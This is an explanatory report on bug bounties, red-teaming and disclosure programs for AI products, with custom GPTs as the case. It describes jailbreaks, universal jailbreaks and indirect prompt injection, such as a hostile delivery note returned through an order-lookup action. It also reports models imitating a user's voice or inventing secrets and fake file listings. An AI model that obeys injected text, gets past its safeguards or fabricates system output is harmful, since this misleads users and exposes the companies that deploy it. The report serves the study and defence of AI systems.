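# Bug Bounties and Public Red-Teaming of AI Products, with Custom GPTs as a Case

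## What are custom GPTs, bug bounties and public red-teaming?

In bug bounties and public red-teaming, a company invites outsiders to attack its products. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for valid reports of flaws, under published rules. Red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would, and it is public when people outside the company can join. Software companies have run bounties since the 1990s. AI companies later adopted both practices for their chatbots, where a flaw may lie in ordinary code or in the behavior of the language model, the trained program that writes the chatbot's answers.

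A custom GPT is a version of OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, that a user has configured for a particular purpose with instructions, files and tools. This user, called the builder, may be a person or an organization. OpenAI runs the custom GPT, and an outside service may supply some of its data. Custom GPTs are a useful case because these parties share responsibility for one product, so when something goes wrong, it is not always obvious whose flaw it is or who would want to hear about it.

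### The parts of a custom GPT

Builders need no programming skills. As OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs* explains, they either fill in a form or describe what they want to ChatGPT, which drafts the settings for them. Some fields, such as the name and the sample questions, are there for users to see. The parts that matter for security are these:

| Part | Who decides what it contains | Who runs it |
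|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Builder | OpenAI |
| Knowledge files | Builder | OpenAI |
| Capabilities | OpenAI; the builder switches them on or off | OpenAI |
| Apps | Builder allows them, user connects an account | Outside service, through ChatGPT |
| Actions | Builder | Outside service, which OpenAI's servers call |
| Language model | OpenAI; the builder recommends one, the user may switch | OpenAI |

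The instructions are hidden text in which the builder describes how the custom GPT should behave in every conversation. Researchers also call this text the system prompt. The model receives it along with the user's messages, and both are in ordinary language. OpenAI trains its models to give the builder's text priority over the user's, but this is a learned tendency and can fail.

Knowledge files are documents that the custom GPT consults when it answers. A builder can attach up to 20 files of up to 512 megabytes each. OpenAI advises builders to keep rules in the instructions and use the files for reference material such as handbooks. Capabilities are OpenAI's own tools, including web search, image generation and a feature that runs calculations and analyzes data.

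Apps and actions both connect a custom GPT to services outside OpenAI, but one custom GPT cannot use both. An app works through an account the user has connected, while an action calls an interface the builder specifies. According to OpenAI's *GPT Actions*, the model turns the user's plain sentence into a structured request, usually to fetch data or to do something in another program, such as filing a support ticket. OpenAI's *Production notes on GPT Actions* states that ChatGPT makes the call from a published range of OpenAI's internet addresses. The request therefore comes from OpenAI's machines rather than the user's computer, and it goes to an address chosen by someone outside OpenAI.

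Some actions do more than look things up, such as booking and paying for a hotel room. OpenAI lets the builder mark such an operation as consequential, and ChatGPT must then ask the user for confirmation every time. If the builder leaves an operation unmarked, ChatGPT offers an "always allow" button if the request is of the type meant for retrieving data, and otherwise treats the operation as consequential.

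Builders cannot read individual conversations with their custom GPTs. However, OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* says that relevant parts of what a user types may be sent to the outside service, and that OpenAI does not audit or control what the service does with them. If the builder also owns that service, as a company would own its order system, the builder receives any text sent to it.

In company and university accounts, workspace administrators and owners also have some control over custom GPTs. OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces* describes how administrators can switch off apps and owners can restrict actions to a list of approved domains. If the list is empty, no actions work. Both settings cover only custom GPTs that members create inside the workspace.

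### From launch to retirement

OpenAI launched custom GPTs on November 6, 2023. *Introducing GPTs* (OpenAI, 2023) announced a public store for later that month, but the store didn't open until January 2024. By then users had created more than 3 million custom GPTs, according to OpenAI's *Introducing the GPT Store*, and the company was using human and automated review to check them against its policies. Far fewer seem to have reached the public. *Custom GPTs werden abgeschaltet* (Januschewsky, 2026) cites an outside estimate of about 159,000 active in the store a few weeks after it opened.

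On September 11, 2026, OpenAI announced in its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* that it planned to retire custom GPTs in favor of plugins. According to the October 26 entry, affected Enterprise workspaces could no longer create new ones. Personal accounts could no longer create them either. The transition applied to every ChatGPT plan, according to OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ*.

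OpenAI set December 11, 2026 as the standard retirement date for custom GPTs. It gave more time to workspaces under FedRAMP, the US government's security program for cloud services, and to Enterprise workspaces with an approved deferral. The later date has since changed. In October, THE Journal's *OpenAI Getting Rid of Custom GPTs and Moving to Plugin Architecture* (2026) gave February 11, 2027 for the Enterprise deferrals. Comms With AI's *Custom GPTs and Gems to Skills*, checked against OpenAI's help pages on December 4, gives February 28, 2027 for both groups, and Januschewsky found the same date three days later. OpenAI tells customers to go by the notice in their own account.

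A plugin, in this new sense, is a package that can combine written instructions (which OpenAI calls skills), reference files and connected apps. In 2023, OpenAI used the same word for a test feature on which it later based the design of actions. When a builder migrates a custom GPT, the instructions become a skill, and the files and apps carry over. Actions do not, so according to THE Journal, builders may have to rebuild them. Migrated plugins start out private. Plugins still combine a builder's text and files with somebody else's service, so much of what testers learned about custom GPTs may well apply to them.

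### Three ways for a customer-help GPT to fail

Suppose a bicycle parts shop builds a custom GPT to help its customers. In the instructions, the shop tells it to be friendly, to quote prices only from the price list, and to offer an unhappy customer up to ten percent off. The price list is a knowledge file, a spreadsheet in which someone has left a column showing what the shop pays its suppliers. An action looks up an order number in the shop's order system and reports where the parcel is.

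A customer might get the custom GPT to print the hidden supplier column or repeat its instructions, which would reveal the ten percent. Researchers have extracted such material from many real custom GPTs. A leak would harm the shop, which can easily delete the column but cannot change how reliably OpenAI's model withholds the remaining hidden text.

Or someone could get around a rule of the model. Suppose a visitor with no interest in bicycles gets the custom GPT to explain how to make a dangerous weapon, which OpenAI's models should refuse to do. The shop has lost nothing except perhaps some reputation, and the same input might work just as well in plain ChatGPT. Only OpenAI can repair this, by further training or by adding filters, and it is hard to be sure afterwards that a differently worded attempt would fail. (A customer who talks the custom GPT into promising half off has broken a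 rule too, but it is the shop's rule, and OpenAI may not regard the matter as its problem.)

The platform's servers could also be exposed. Each order lookup makes OpenAI's servers send a request to an address the shop supplied. A bug in the code that handles these requests might let an outsider reach internal systems or other customers' data, and the shop could not prevent it. Of the shop's problems, this is the most familiar to security engineers, who can reproduce the bug, fix the code and check that the fix works.

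### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

The visitor who obtained the weapon instructions used a jailbreak, an input that makes a model produce output its safeguards should block. Many jailbreaks work for one request and fail for the next. A universal jailbreak is more dangerous because it works across a whole set of forbidden questions, so an attacker doesn't need to find a new one for each question.

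Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker may type it directly into the chat. The injection is indirect when the attacker hides the text in material that the model reads, such as a web page, a file or the data that an action returns. In the bicycle shop, the order system might store delivery notes that buyers write. If the order lookup returned such a note and the model treated its text as a command, the buyer who wrote it would be steering someone else's conversation.

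The terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" overlap, and people use them loosely. In practice, the user is normally the attacker in a jailbreak, working against the company's rules, whereas in an indirect prompt injection the user is usually the victim and may never see the text that caused the harm.

### Ways of inviting outsiders

A disclosure policy is the simplest arrangement. It is a company's published rules for reporting flaws, with or without payment. A bug bounty offers payment for reports. Its rules define a scope, which is the set of products and kinds of failure that reports can cover. They often also include a safe harbor, the company's promise not to take action against testers who follow the rules. The company first triages incoming reports, sorting them by whether they are valid, how severe the flaw is and who should fix it. For the bicycle shop, deciding who should fix each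 flaw would be a good part of triage, because a leaked price list, a forbidden answer and an exposed server would each need a different person to fix them.

Red-teaming is the broader activity, and companies also do it with their own staff. For outsiders it usually takes the form of an invited campaign, in which the company selects the testers and may give them access that the public lacks. A public contest is a time-limited event in which many outsiders attack a system for prizes or rank. The usual arrangements look like this, though individual programs depart from them:

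| Arrangement | Who may take part | What earns money | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure policy | Anyone | Nothing, unless a bounty also applies | The company; the public if someone publishes |
| Bug bounty | Anyone who accepts the rules, or invited testers in a private program | Each valid report, by severity | The company first; publication often needs its consent |
| Invited red-teaming | Testers whom the company selects | Time spent, sometimes findings | The company, which may release a summary |
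| Public contest | Anyone who meets the entry rules | Rank or a successful attack | Organizers and sponsors; often the public, through rankings, data or a paper |

What a company pays for affects what it can learn. Contest organizers can log every attempt and calculate an attack success rate, the share of attempts they judge successful. A bounty normally produces no such figure, because the company receives only the reports that testers choose to send and has no count of failed attempts. The missing data matters to anyone who wants security assurance, which is justified confidence that a system resists a stated kind of attack.

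### How bounties passed from software to AI

Netscape, the maker of an early web browser, started one of the first well-known bug bounties in 1995. The reasoning behind such programs has changed little since. Someone who finds a flaw can report it to the company, publish it or sell it, and a bounty makes reporting it to the company legal and worthwhile.

In 2020 a group of AI researchers proposed extending bug bounties to bias and safety problems in AI. They argued that people with no tie to an AI developer had too little reason to look for such problems and no formal way to report them. Journalists, civil society groups and academics had done most of this work, and some of them had uncovered racial bias in an algorithm that affected millions of patients. The researchers asked developers to run trial bounties and listed what developers would have to decide first, including how much to pay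 for problems of different severity, how to judge submissions, when to disclose them and how to avoid rewarding the wrong kind of work.

The group also noted that a company buying a report of a software flaw normally expects to fix it, whereas a biased or unsafe model may have no ready fix. The researchers suggested that a bounty could be worth paying even then, because users would at least get an accurate account of the system's limits. They cautioned that some problems would stay hidden despite a bounty, and that there might be too few bounty hunters to provide strong assurance. For developers' own testing, they recommended red-teaming, with more sharing of methods between companies.

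Twitter tried out a bias bounty the following year, inviting outsiders to find harms in the program that cropped users' photos. Twitter called it a bounty, but it was closer to a public contest because it had a closing date and ranked prizes.

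## How do AI companies invite outsiders to attack their products?

OpenAI has used every common arrangement, from a bounty that anyone can join to contracts with security firms. Testers in the closed arrangements usually have to keep their findings secret.

### Open security bounties

OpenAI opened its first bug bounty on April 11, 2023. *Announcing OpenAI's Bug Bounty Program* (OpenAI, 2023) invited security researchers, hackers and enthusiasts to report flaws for rewards of $200 to $20,000. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounties for other firms, managed the submissions and payments. *OpenAI will pay you to join its 'bug bounty program'* (Pringle, 2023) reports that hundreds of people signed up and that they had found 14 flaws within 24 hours.

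Participants in a program like this use the same accounts and features as any customer, and they must report flaws in enough detail for the company to reproduce them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs its public security bounty through HackerOne, a competitor of Bugcrowd. Anthropic pays nothing for a report too vague to reproduce, and testers must open their accounts with a HackerOne email address so that the company can check what they did. In May 2026 Anthropic closed a separate, unpaid disclosure program and directed all new reports to the bounty. The public may learn little more than the total number of flaws, such as those first 14 at OpenAI.

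A tester who found a bug in the servers that call the bicycle shop's order system would report it to this program. The program was never meant for cases like the visitor who asked about weapons. In 2023 OpenAI told testers to submit model safety issues through a separate form because they were not discrete bugs that it could fix directly, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*.

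OpenAI has kept the security bounty open and raised the rewards more than once. The top payout is now $172,000 with bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). The same November announcement promised short campaigns that pay extra for testing newly launched features. These campaigns give OpenAI some influence over what testers target, which they otherwise choose themselves.

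### Open safety bounties

For almost three years, OpenAI had no public bounty for harmful behavior by its models, until it opened one on March 25, 2026. OpenAI (2026) said in *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program* that it would accept reports of abuse and safety risks that do not qualify as security vulnerabilities. Researchers apply through the program's page and, like the security testers, work on released products. Tom Quinn, writing for the news site digit.fyi, reported a maximum reward of $7,500, compared with $100,000 for the security bounty.

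Much of the program concerns agents, AI products that carry out tasks for a user, such as browsing a website or filling in a form. A tester might show that a prompt injection can make a user's agent leak private data. OpenAI requires such an attack to work at least half the time. An ordinary software bug usually recurs when someone repeats the same steps, but a language model can respond differently to the same input, so one success could be a fluke. For agent behavior outside the listed categories, the tester must show that material harm is plausible.

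The program also covers ways of evading account bans or controls against automated use, and model output that exposes OpenAI's proprietary information. OpenAI's safety and security teams triage the reports together and can move them between the two bounties. This helps testers because it's often unclear whether an agent that leaks data has a code problem or a model problem. In the announcement, OpenAI doesn't commit to publishing what testers find.

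OpenAI's open program still excludes jailbreaks, but Anthropic accepts some from the public. In 2026 the US government reportedly shut down access to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch, because of an alleged jailbreak that produced help with cyberattacks. When the model returned in July, Anthropic announced a HackerOne program for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes the program's terms. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, but Anthropic does not pay for reports. Testers can publish their findings once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and they can warn other companies whose models have the same weakness.

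Anthropic also published a draft scale for grading cyber jailbreaks from 0 to 4. A jailbreak scores higher if it gives attackers abilities that their existing tools lack, if it works for many kinds of attack, if it takes little effort to turn into a working attack, and if it is easy to discover. Anthropic can raise the level at its discretion but cannot lower it. Before submitting a finding, testers can therefore estimate how serious the company should consider it, which is rare for jailbreaks.

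### Invited campaigns under a confidentiality agreement

OpenAI invites selected testers to look for jailbreaks that could help someone make a biological weapon, and has them sign a nondisclosure agreement. The first campaign, in July 2025, tested ChatGPT agent, a product that could carry out tasks on the web by itself. According to OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), the company prepared ten questions about biological and chemical dangers that the model should refuse to answer. The prize was $25,000 for the first tester to find a single jailbreak that got answers to all ten, starting from an empty conversation each time. The first team to get all ten answers with several different jailbreaks would receive $10,000.

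OpenAI invited people from its list of trusted biology red-teamers and considered applications from others with experience in AI red-teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk. Applicants gave their name, affiliation and track record, and described their plan in 150 words. Participants needed an existing ChatGPT account. Because the product was already public, an invitation mainly gave them entry to the bounty platform, permission to attack the product and a chance at the reward.

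OpenAI ran another campaign on GPT-5, and then one on GPT-5.5 that became a permanent program:

| Start | What testers could attack | What one universal jailbreak had to achieve | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Answers to ten biological and chemical questions | $25,000 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop, an app for OpenAI's coding agent | Answers to five biological questions without setting off moderation | $25,000, later $50,000 |
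| July 2026, ongoing | GPT-5.6, then later models | Defeat of OpenAI's predefined biosafety challenge | $50,000 |

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) set an application period from April 23 to June 22. On July 9, *OpenAI Bio Bug Bounty* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that the program would continue indefinitely and always accept applications. Earlier applicants did not have to reapply. Accepted testers who find a jailbreak can now report it without waiting for the next campaign.

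The earlier rounds strictly limited which products counted. Someone who found a universal jailbreak in a custom GPT would have earned nothing without showing that it also worked in ChatGPT agent, or later in Codex Desktop. In both the 2025 campaign and the GPT-5.5 one, the NDA covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications, so any public account of the results had to come from OpenAI or have its permission.

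Anthropic has run invited programs for longer. It began with a private bounty for safety problems in its released models, and in 2024 extended this to safeguards it had not yet released. In the next round, described in Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), testers attacked a new version of its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters that follow a written list of principles about which content to allow and focus on weapons-related information. Testing the filters before release gave Anthropic a chance to fix weaknesses before anyone could exploit them. OpenAI's biology campaigns, by contrast, have mostly tested products already in use.

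Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* describes the current version, a standing program that gives accepted testers free access to a model with the same filters as the company's most advanced public one. Testers also receive the harmful biological questions that a jailbreak must get the model to answer. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, depending on how detailed and accurate the answers are. It also uses the attacks to check whether its monitoring systems detect them. Participants may disclose that the program exists and that they are in it, but they need permission to describe a jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has fixed, or to reveal the questions, the filters or the other participants. Anthropic may keep and publish the data indefinitely.

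A company may publish as little as one sentence about the results of its bounty testing. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it said that testers had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of bounty testing, according to Security Point Break's *Anthropic puts Mythos on a leash* (2026). The company added that preventing such jailbreaks completely was probably impossible. The number of hours does not show how many people took part, how skilled they were or how close any of them came to finding a universal jailbreak.

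IBM asked HackerOne to invite researchers to jailbreak its Granite models and set aside up to $100,000 in total rewards. Granite is openly licensed, so anyone can download a model and attack it, but only invited researchers could be paid for doing so. IBM had them attack Granite with its companion filter, Granite Guardian, switched on, because it expects businesses to use the two together and saw little value in attacks that the filter already stops. It planned to use the successful attacks to generate new training data for the models.

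### Hired experts and security firms

OpenAI has also brought in outside experts to test its models before release, starting in 2022 with the image generator DALL-E 2. According to Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, the company first decides which risks matter most for the new model and then looks for people who know about them. For GPT-4 the priorities included the natural sciences and cybersecurity, while for DALL-E 3 they were misleading images and bias. The experts may be individuals, academic groups or firms that specialize in red-teaming.

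Invited testers can get much deeper access than bounty hunters. OpenAI sometimes gives them an early model without its safeguards, which shows what the model could do if every protection failed. But the model keeps changing, so some findings are obsolete by the time it is released. Testing the finished product avoids this problem, but users already have the product when the testers find a flaw. Ahmad and colleagues suggest choosing the level of access according to what the company wants to learn.

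The experts also have more to document. OpenAI usually asks them to record each prompt with the model's answer, the kind of risk, its severity and the reasons for that rating. Staff can turn these records into automated tests that check later versions for the same problems.

OpenAI publishes some of the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany its major models. Testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found that it occasionally imitated the user's voice without being asked. DALL-E testers found a kind of wording that got past the protections against sexual images, and OpenAI strengthened those protections before release. OpenAI chooses which findings to include, so the record is incomplete, but it is more informative than a statement that no attack succeeded.

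Security firms look for weaknesses in the company's computers as well as its models. In 2025 OpenAI hired SpecterOps to simulate attacks on its corporate, cloud and production systems, according to Abdullahi's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max*. More recently, OpenAI has organized security sprints, in which staff use its own models to find and fix vulnerabilities across the company. One sprint involved more than 250 people, according to OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing*.

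On November 2, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Preparing our next security sprint to harden OpenAI* that researchers from an outside firm, Cathedral, would join its next sprint. They would work alongside OpenAI's teams, using its models to challenge its defenses. Four days later, OpenAI announced that another firm, Hacktron, would test the connections between its systems and outside services, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026) reported. Custom GPTs and plugins both depend on such connections. Both announcements came before the testing, so for now they show only what OpenAI wants examined.

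### Companies that do not invite jailbreak reports

Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only developers of leading models with a definite route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from any disclosure programs they had and accepted only conventional security flaws, such as those that give access to another user's account.

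Google says a disclosure program is the wrong tool for jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work by people from several disciplines. It asks users to report bad answers through the product instead. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this, they could give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but they received no acknowledgment and had nowhere to explain how they had produced it. A second form, for illegal content, came with a warning that Google might take no action. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also disagree with Google's reasoning, since some defenses can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

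SpaceXAI provides an email address for reporting problems with its models. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent it a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. This is a single report, and Barton-Cooper is not a neutral witness to how the company handled it, but sending only an automated reply to such an email is a serious failure even if it happened only once.

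Google and Microsoft worked with Anthropic on the cyber jailbreak scale, which rates how serious a jailbreak is. But Google does not accept jailbreak reports through its own disclosure program.

### What should be in place before a program opens

*From bugs to bypasses* is joint 2025 guidance from two British government bodies, the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises on computer security, and the AI Security Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. It covers programs that collect "safeguard bypasses," a term that includes jailbreaks, whether or not they pay for reports. The Institute drew partly on its experience judging a public contest for attacks on AI agents.

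A developer must first be able to manage ordinary security problems and handle reports from outsiders responsibly, or it may mishandle the bypasses that people send in, according to the advice Rowe summarizes in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*. A company that loses track of reports about its website is unlikely to do better with reports about its model, which are harder to judge.

A developer should review its safeguards internally and address any weaknesses it finds before inviting outsiders, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. That way, it avoids paying outsiders to find flaws its own staff could have found. The program needs a clearly defined scope so that participants know what counts as success. The developer should also make reports easy to track and reproduce, for example by giving each one a unique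 number and letting testers copy and share the relevant conversation.

OpenAI's biology campaigns have a clear scope. Testers must get answers to ten set questions, starting from an empty conversation, although OpenAI still decides whether an answer is good enough. Triage is more of a problem for open programs. The British authors expected sorting and managing reports to take considerable effort, and they warned that having a program does not in itself make a model safer. They left several questions open, including how public such programs should be and how companies should cooperate when one attack works on several models.

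### Open or invited?

An open program can reach people the company would never have thought to invite. When a company selects its testers, its idea of who is qualified limits what they are likely to find. A company has little reason to accept that limit for flaws in ordinary code, because a flaw's details are much less useful to an attacker once the company has repaired its servers.

Biology is different because a successful jailbreak produces text that could help someone build a weapon, and the text remains dangerous after the company has blocked the jailbreak. The test questions are also sensitive, since they indicate which knowledge the company most wants to withhold. It also takes some expertise to tell a dangerous answer from a plausible but useless one. Anthropic said it restricted its 2025 program to invited testers for a more practical reason, so that it could answer submissions promptly.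 Thousands of weak reports would make that difficult.

These are good reasons to choose testers carefully and keep dangerous answers secret, but they do not obviously justify silence about everything else. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the current NDAs protect companies' reputations more than the public. The company grades each jailbreak by standards that outsiders cannot see, and it benefits from being able to say that its model withstood the testing. A participant who disagrees with the grade cannot show the evidence to anyone else. It is also unclear whether participants may warn another company that the same jailbreak works on its model. If they may not, secrecy could leave people less safe.

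An NDA also binds only those who sign it. Others can still attack the public product, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that many prefer to publish their jailbreaks on social media. Some qualified people may not take part because of the NDA. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote one online commenter who said the GPT-5.5 campaign matched their interests but that an NDA was "a lot to ask." Both have a stake in the issue, since Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for their developers. But readers can easily verify their complaint about the contracts because the companies publish the relevant terms.

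They propose that NDAs should still cover harmful answers and complete prompts, to keep the most dangerous material private, but that testers should be free to describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. Testers could also inform governments and other affected companies. However, even a general description might help someone find a variation that still works. Anthropic evidently considers that risk acceptable for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, where it lets testers publish by agreement, but it has not extended the same terms to biology.

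Barton-Cooper and Gleave would eventually like an independent organization to receive jailbreak reports, grade them by a common standard and notify every affected company at once. The CERT Coordination Center has done something similar for ordinary software since 1988, passing reports to the companies concerned and arranging when to publish them. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the center's existing process. The tool is at an early stage, and AI companies are free to ignore its reports.

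## Which failures count as bugs?

Before a company can accept or reject a report, it has to decide what counts as a flaw. In ordinary software this is mostly settled. A vulnerability is anything that lets an attacker see confidential data, alter data without permission or disrupt the service. People disagree about whether this definition is enough for language models.

On one view, a chatbot that leaks private data has a bug like any other. Suppose one attacker obtains a company's customer records by typing database commands into a search box, an old technique called SQL injection, and another types a message that makes the company's chatbot print the same records. The company loses the same data both times, so it should pay for a report of either flaw. It needs no new policy and can add the chatbot to the list of products that testers may attack.

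On the other view, model failures need rules of their own. When ordinary code goes wrong, programmers can usually find the faulty line. A language model learns how to answer a question about poisons from vast amounts of text, not from a rule a programmer wrote, and it may apply what it learned in one conversation but not in the next. Some of the harm also has nothing to do with the traditional goals. A chatbot can explain how to make a nerve agent while running normally and exposing no customer's data. For such cases, some researchers prefer the broader word "flaw," meaning any unexpected behavior outside what the model's designers intended.

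### What companies' policies cover

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) examines how companies answer this question in practice. The researchers took 264 companies, including model developers and makers of coding assistants and data science platforms, from product lists kept by Gartner, a market research firm. They searched the bounty platforms, the web and the files in which websites list their security contacts, and found 168 policies or contact pages. They recorded which AI failures each one accepted or ruled out, and used archived copies to follow changes up to August 2025.

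Ninety-six of the companies, or 36%, had no public channel for reports, not even an email address. About 40% ran a bounty, 16% accepted reports under published rules but didn't pay for them, and the remaining 8% offered little more than a contact address. Only 8% of model developers lacked a channel, compared with 68% of data science platforms, which may be harder for outsiders to reach and attack.

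Just 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI risks in their policies. Piao and colleagues counted how often these policies put each kind of failure in or out of scope:

| Kind of failure | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
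| Hallucination (false statements presented as fact) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

These percentages are based on very few policies. If one more of the seven companies that mention hallucination accepted it, the share would double. Each percentage also leaves out companies that never mention the failure. Only three of the 264 companies explicitly accepted jailbreaks, which is 27% of those that mention them. Piao and colleagues give slightly different percentages in different places (17% and 14% for hallucination, 45% and 42% for harmful output). The table follows their counts.

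Companies nearly always accept failures they describe by their effect on security, such as access to someone else's data. These failures were in scope in 29 of 32 mentions. Companies are less consistent about failures they describe by technique, and least willing to accept those that consist only of something the model wrote. The labels overlap, though. A prompt injection that leaks a customer's records is also unauthorized access to data, and a tester may do better by reporting it as unauthorized access.

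Most companies seem to manage without special rules for AI, perhaps because they think their existing rules are sufficient or because they haven't thought about it. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, fixed a flaw that let a prompt injection run an attacker's code on a user's machine, even though its policy did not mention AI. Of the 33 bounties with public prices for AI flaws, 20 set the same prices as for other flaws. But Google and Microsoft, which handle some of the largest numbers of reports, have written separate rules for AI. Piao and colleagues suggest that experience with such reports may lead companies to want special rules.

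Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 publicly reported incidents involving the companies. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of these incidents, but only about 5% of the companies accepted reports of such problems. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because journalists can easily see a chatbot spreading falsehoods, whereas a company may fix a security flaw without anyone noticing. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies at least collect these reports and track the trends, but do not ask companies to pay for all of them.

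### Why companies exclude jailbreaks

The usual explanation, which OpenAI has given since 2023, is that a jailbreak has no discrete fix. Google adds in its policy that complete mitigation may be "completely infeasible." Good evidence supports this. In December 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that safeguards had improved but that it had still bypassed those of every system it tested (UKTN, *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds*, 2025).

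But a company can make jailbreaks much harder without eliminating them. When the Institute tested the safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT agent, it found more than a dozen vulnerabilities. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, these findings led OpenAI to change its products, policy enforcement and filter training. A bounty hunter's report might be less useful, because the Institute had much deeper access, but it would still be of some use.

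Developers also differ widely in how well they prevent jailbreaks. In July 2026 FAR.AI measured the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the jailbreak attempts, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each defeated for less than $300. FAR.AI is Gleave's organization and has an interest in showing that better safeguards are possible. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, so that model is not unbreakable. Still, the large difference in cost suggests that developers can do something about jailbreaks.

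The companies' argument is stronger when it concerns payment. Research by one of the two authors found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, all made by combining simple public techniques. A company that paid for each one might be paying repeatedly for the same weakness. Ordinary bounties avoid this by paying only the first person to report a flaw, but it is hard to tell when two jailbreak reports describe the same flaw. This is a reason to limit payments, but it doesn't justify refusing to read the reports.

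Google also objects that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. This is a reasonable objection in ordinary security, where a person who can damage only their own account has not attacked anybody, and it also holds when a user gets a chatbot to swear at them. But the victim of a jailbreak may be someone who never took part in the conversation. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to help them design explosives and plan attacks, and that Russian cybercriminals have also used jailbreaks.

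How much a jailbreak matters therefore depends on what the model's answer adds to what the user could already find or do. A company often cannot tell this from the jailbreak report. Infosecurity Magazine noted that the joint British guidance on safeguard bypasses did not settle how to judge severity when the circumstances of use are unknown. Anthropic has drafted a scale to try to answer this question for cyber jailbreaks.

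Seven companies in the study by Piao and colleagues excluded some AI failures as expected behavior. Skyscanner, the travel search company, called some of these failures "acceptable behavior from LLM models." In support of this position, Piao and colleagues point out that nobody expects a spell-checker to stop correcting an abusive letter. A chatbot that improves the same letter has also worked as designed, and people have only recently expected software to prevent this kind of harm.

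The comparison with spell-checkers fails once a company has trained its model to refuse certain requests and told the public about it. Makers of spell-checkers never promised to stop abusive letters, but AI companies do promise that their models will not help build weapons. When a model helps anyway, a safeguard has failed. The company may have expected occasional failures, but it still has reason to find out how they happen, just as a lock maker does. The companies have a stronger case for not counting hallucinations as bugs, because they warn users that answers may be wrong and they learn little from one more wrong answer.

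Eight companies excluded AI failures that had no demonstrable impact, and five cited poor reproducibility. Demonstrable impact and reproducibility can be reasonable standards of evidence, but neither justifies excluding every jailbreak, because some testers can repeatedly demonstrate serious harm.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that companies also exclude jailbreaks for a reason they would not put in a policy. A written report of a dangerous jailbreak could later help someone prove in court that the company knew about the danger and did nothing. Legal scholars raised this possibility in 2024, and companies do care about liability. In April 2026, OpenAI testified for a bill to limit liability for mass harm from advanced AI, though it later retreated from that position. The incentive is plausible, but there is no direct evidence that it led any company to exclude jailbreaks.

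### How OpenAI's line has moved

Under the 2024 rules of its security bounty, OpenAI would not pay for jailbreaks or for getting the model to say bad things, explain how to do them or write malicious code. The rules also excluded several behaviors that can look like a security breach. A model asked for a secret may invent one. It may simulate a computer and print a convincing list of files that do not exist. It may also run real code, as OpenAI intends, inside a sandbox, an isolated environment from which the code should not be able to affect anything else.

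OpenAI made an exception for anything with an additional, directly verifiable security impact on one of the covered services. This is very close to the view that only the effect matters. A strange answer earned no reward by itself, but it could qualify if it gave an attacker access to OpenAI's servers. Even with this narrow definition, the program had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities by March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

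In 2025 OpenAI began paying for some jailbreaks in its invited biology campaigns. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) avoided most of the difficulties of judging such reports by setting questions that made clear what counted as success and by allowing smaller awards for partial results. So OpenAI was willing to treat a jailbreak as a payable flaw, even without a discrete fix, once it had defined success and decided who could try in advance.

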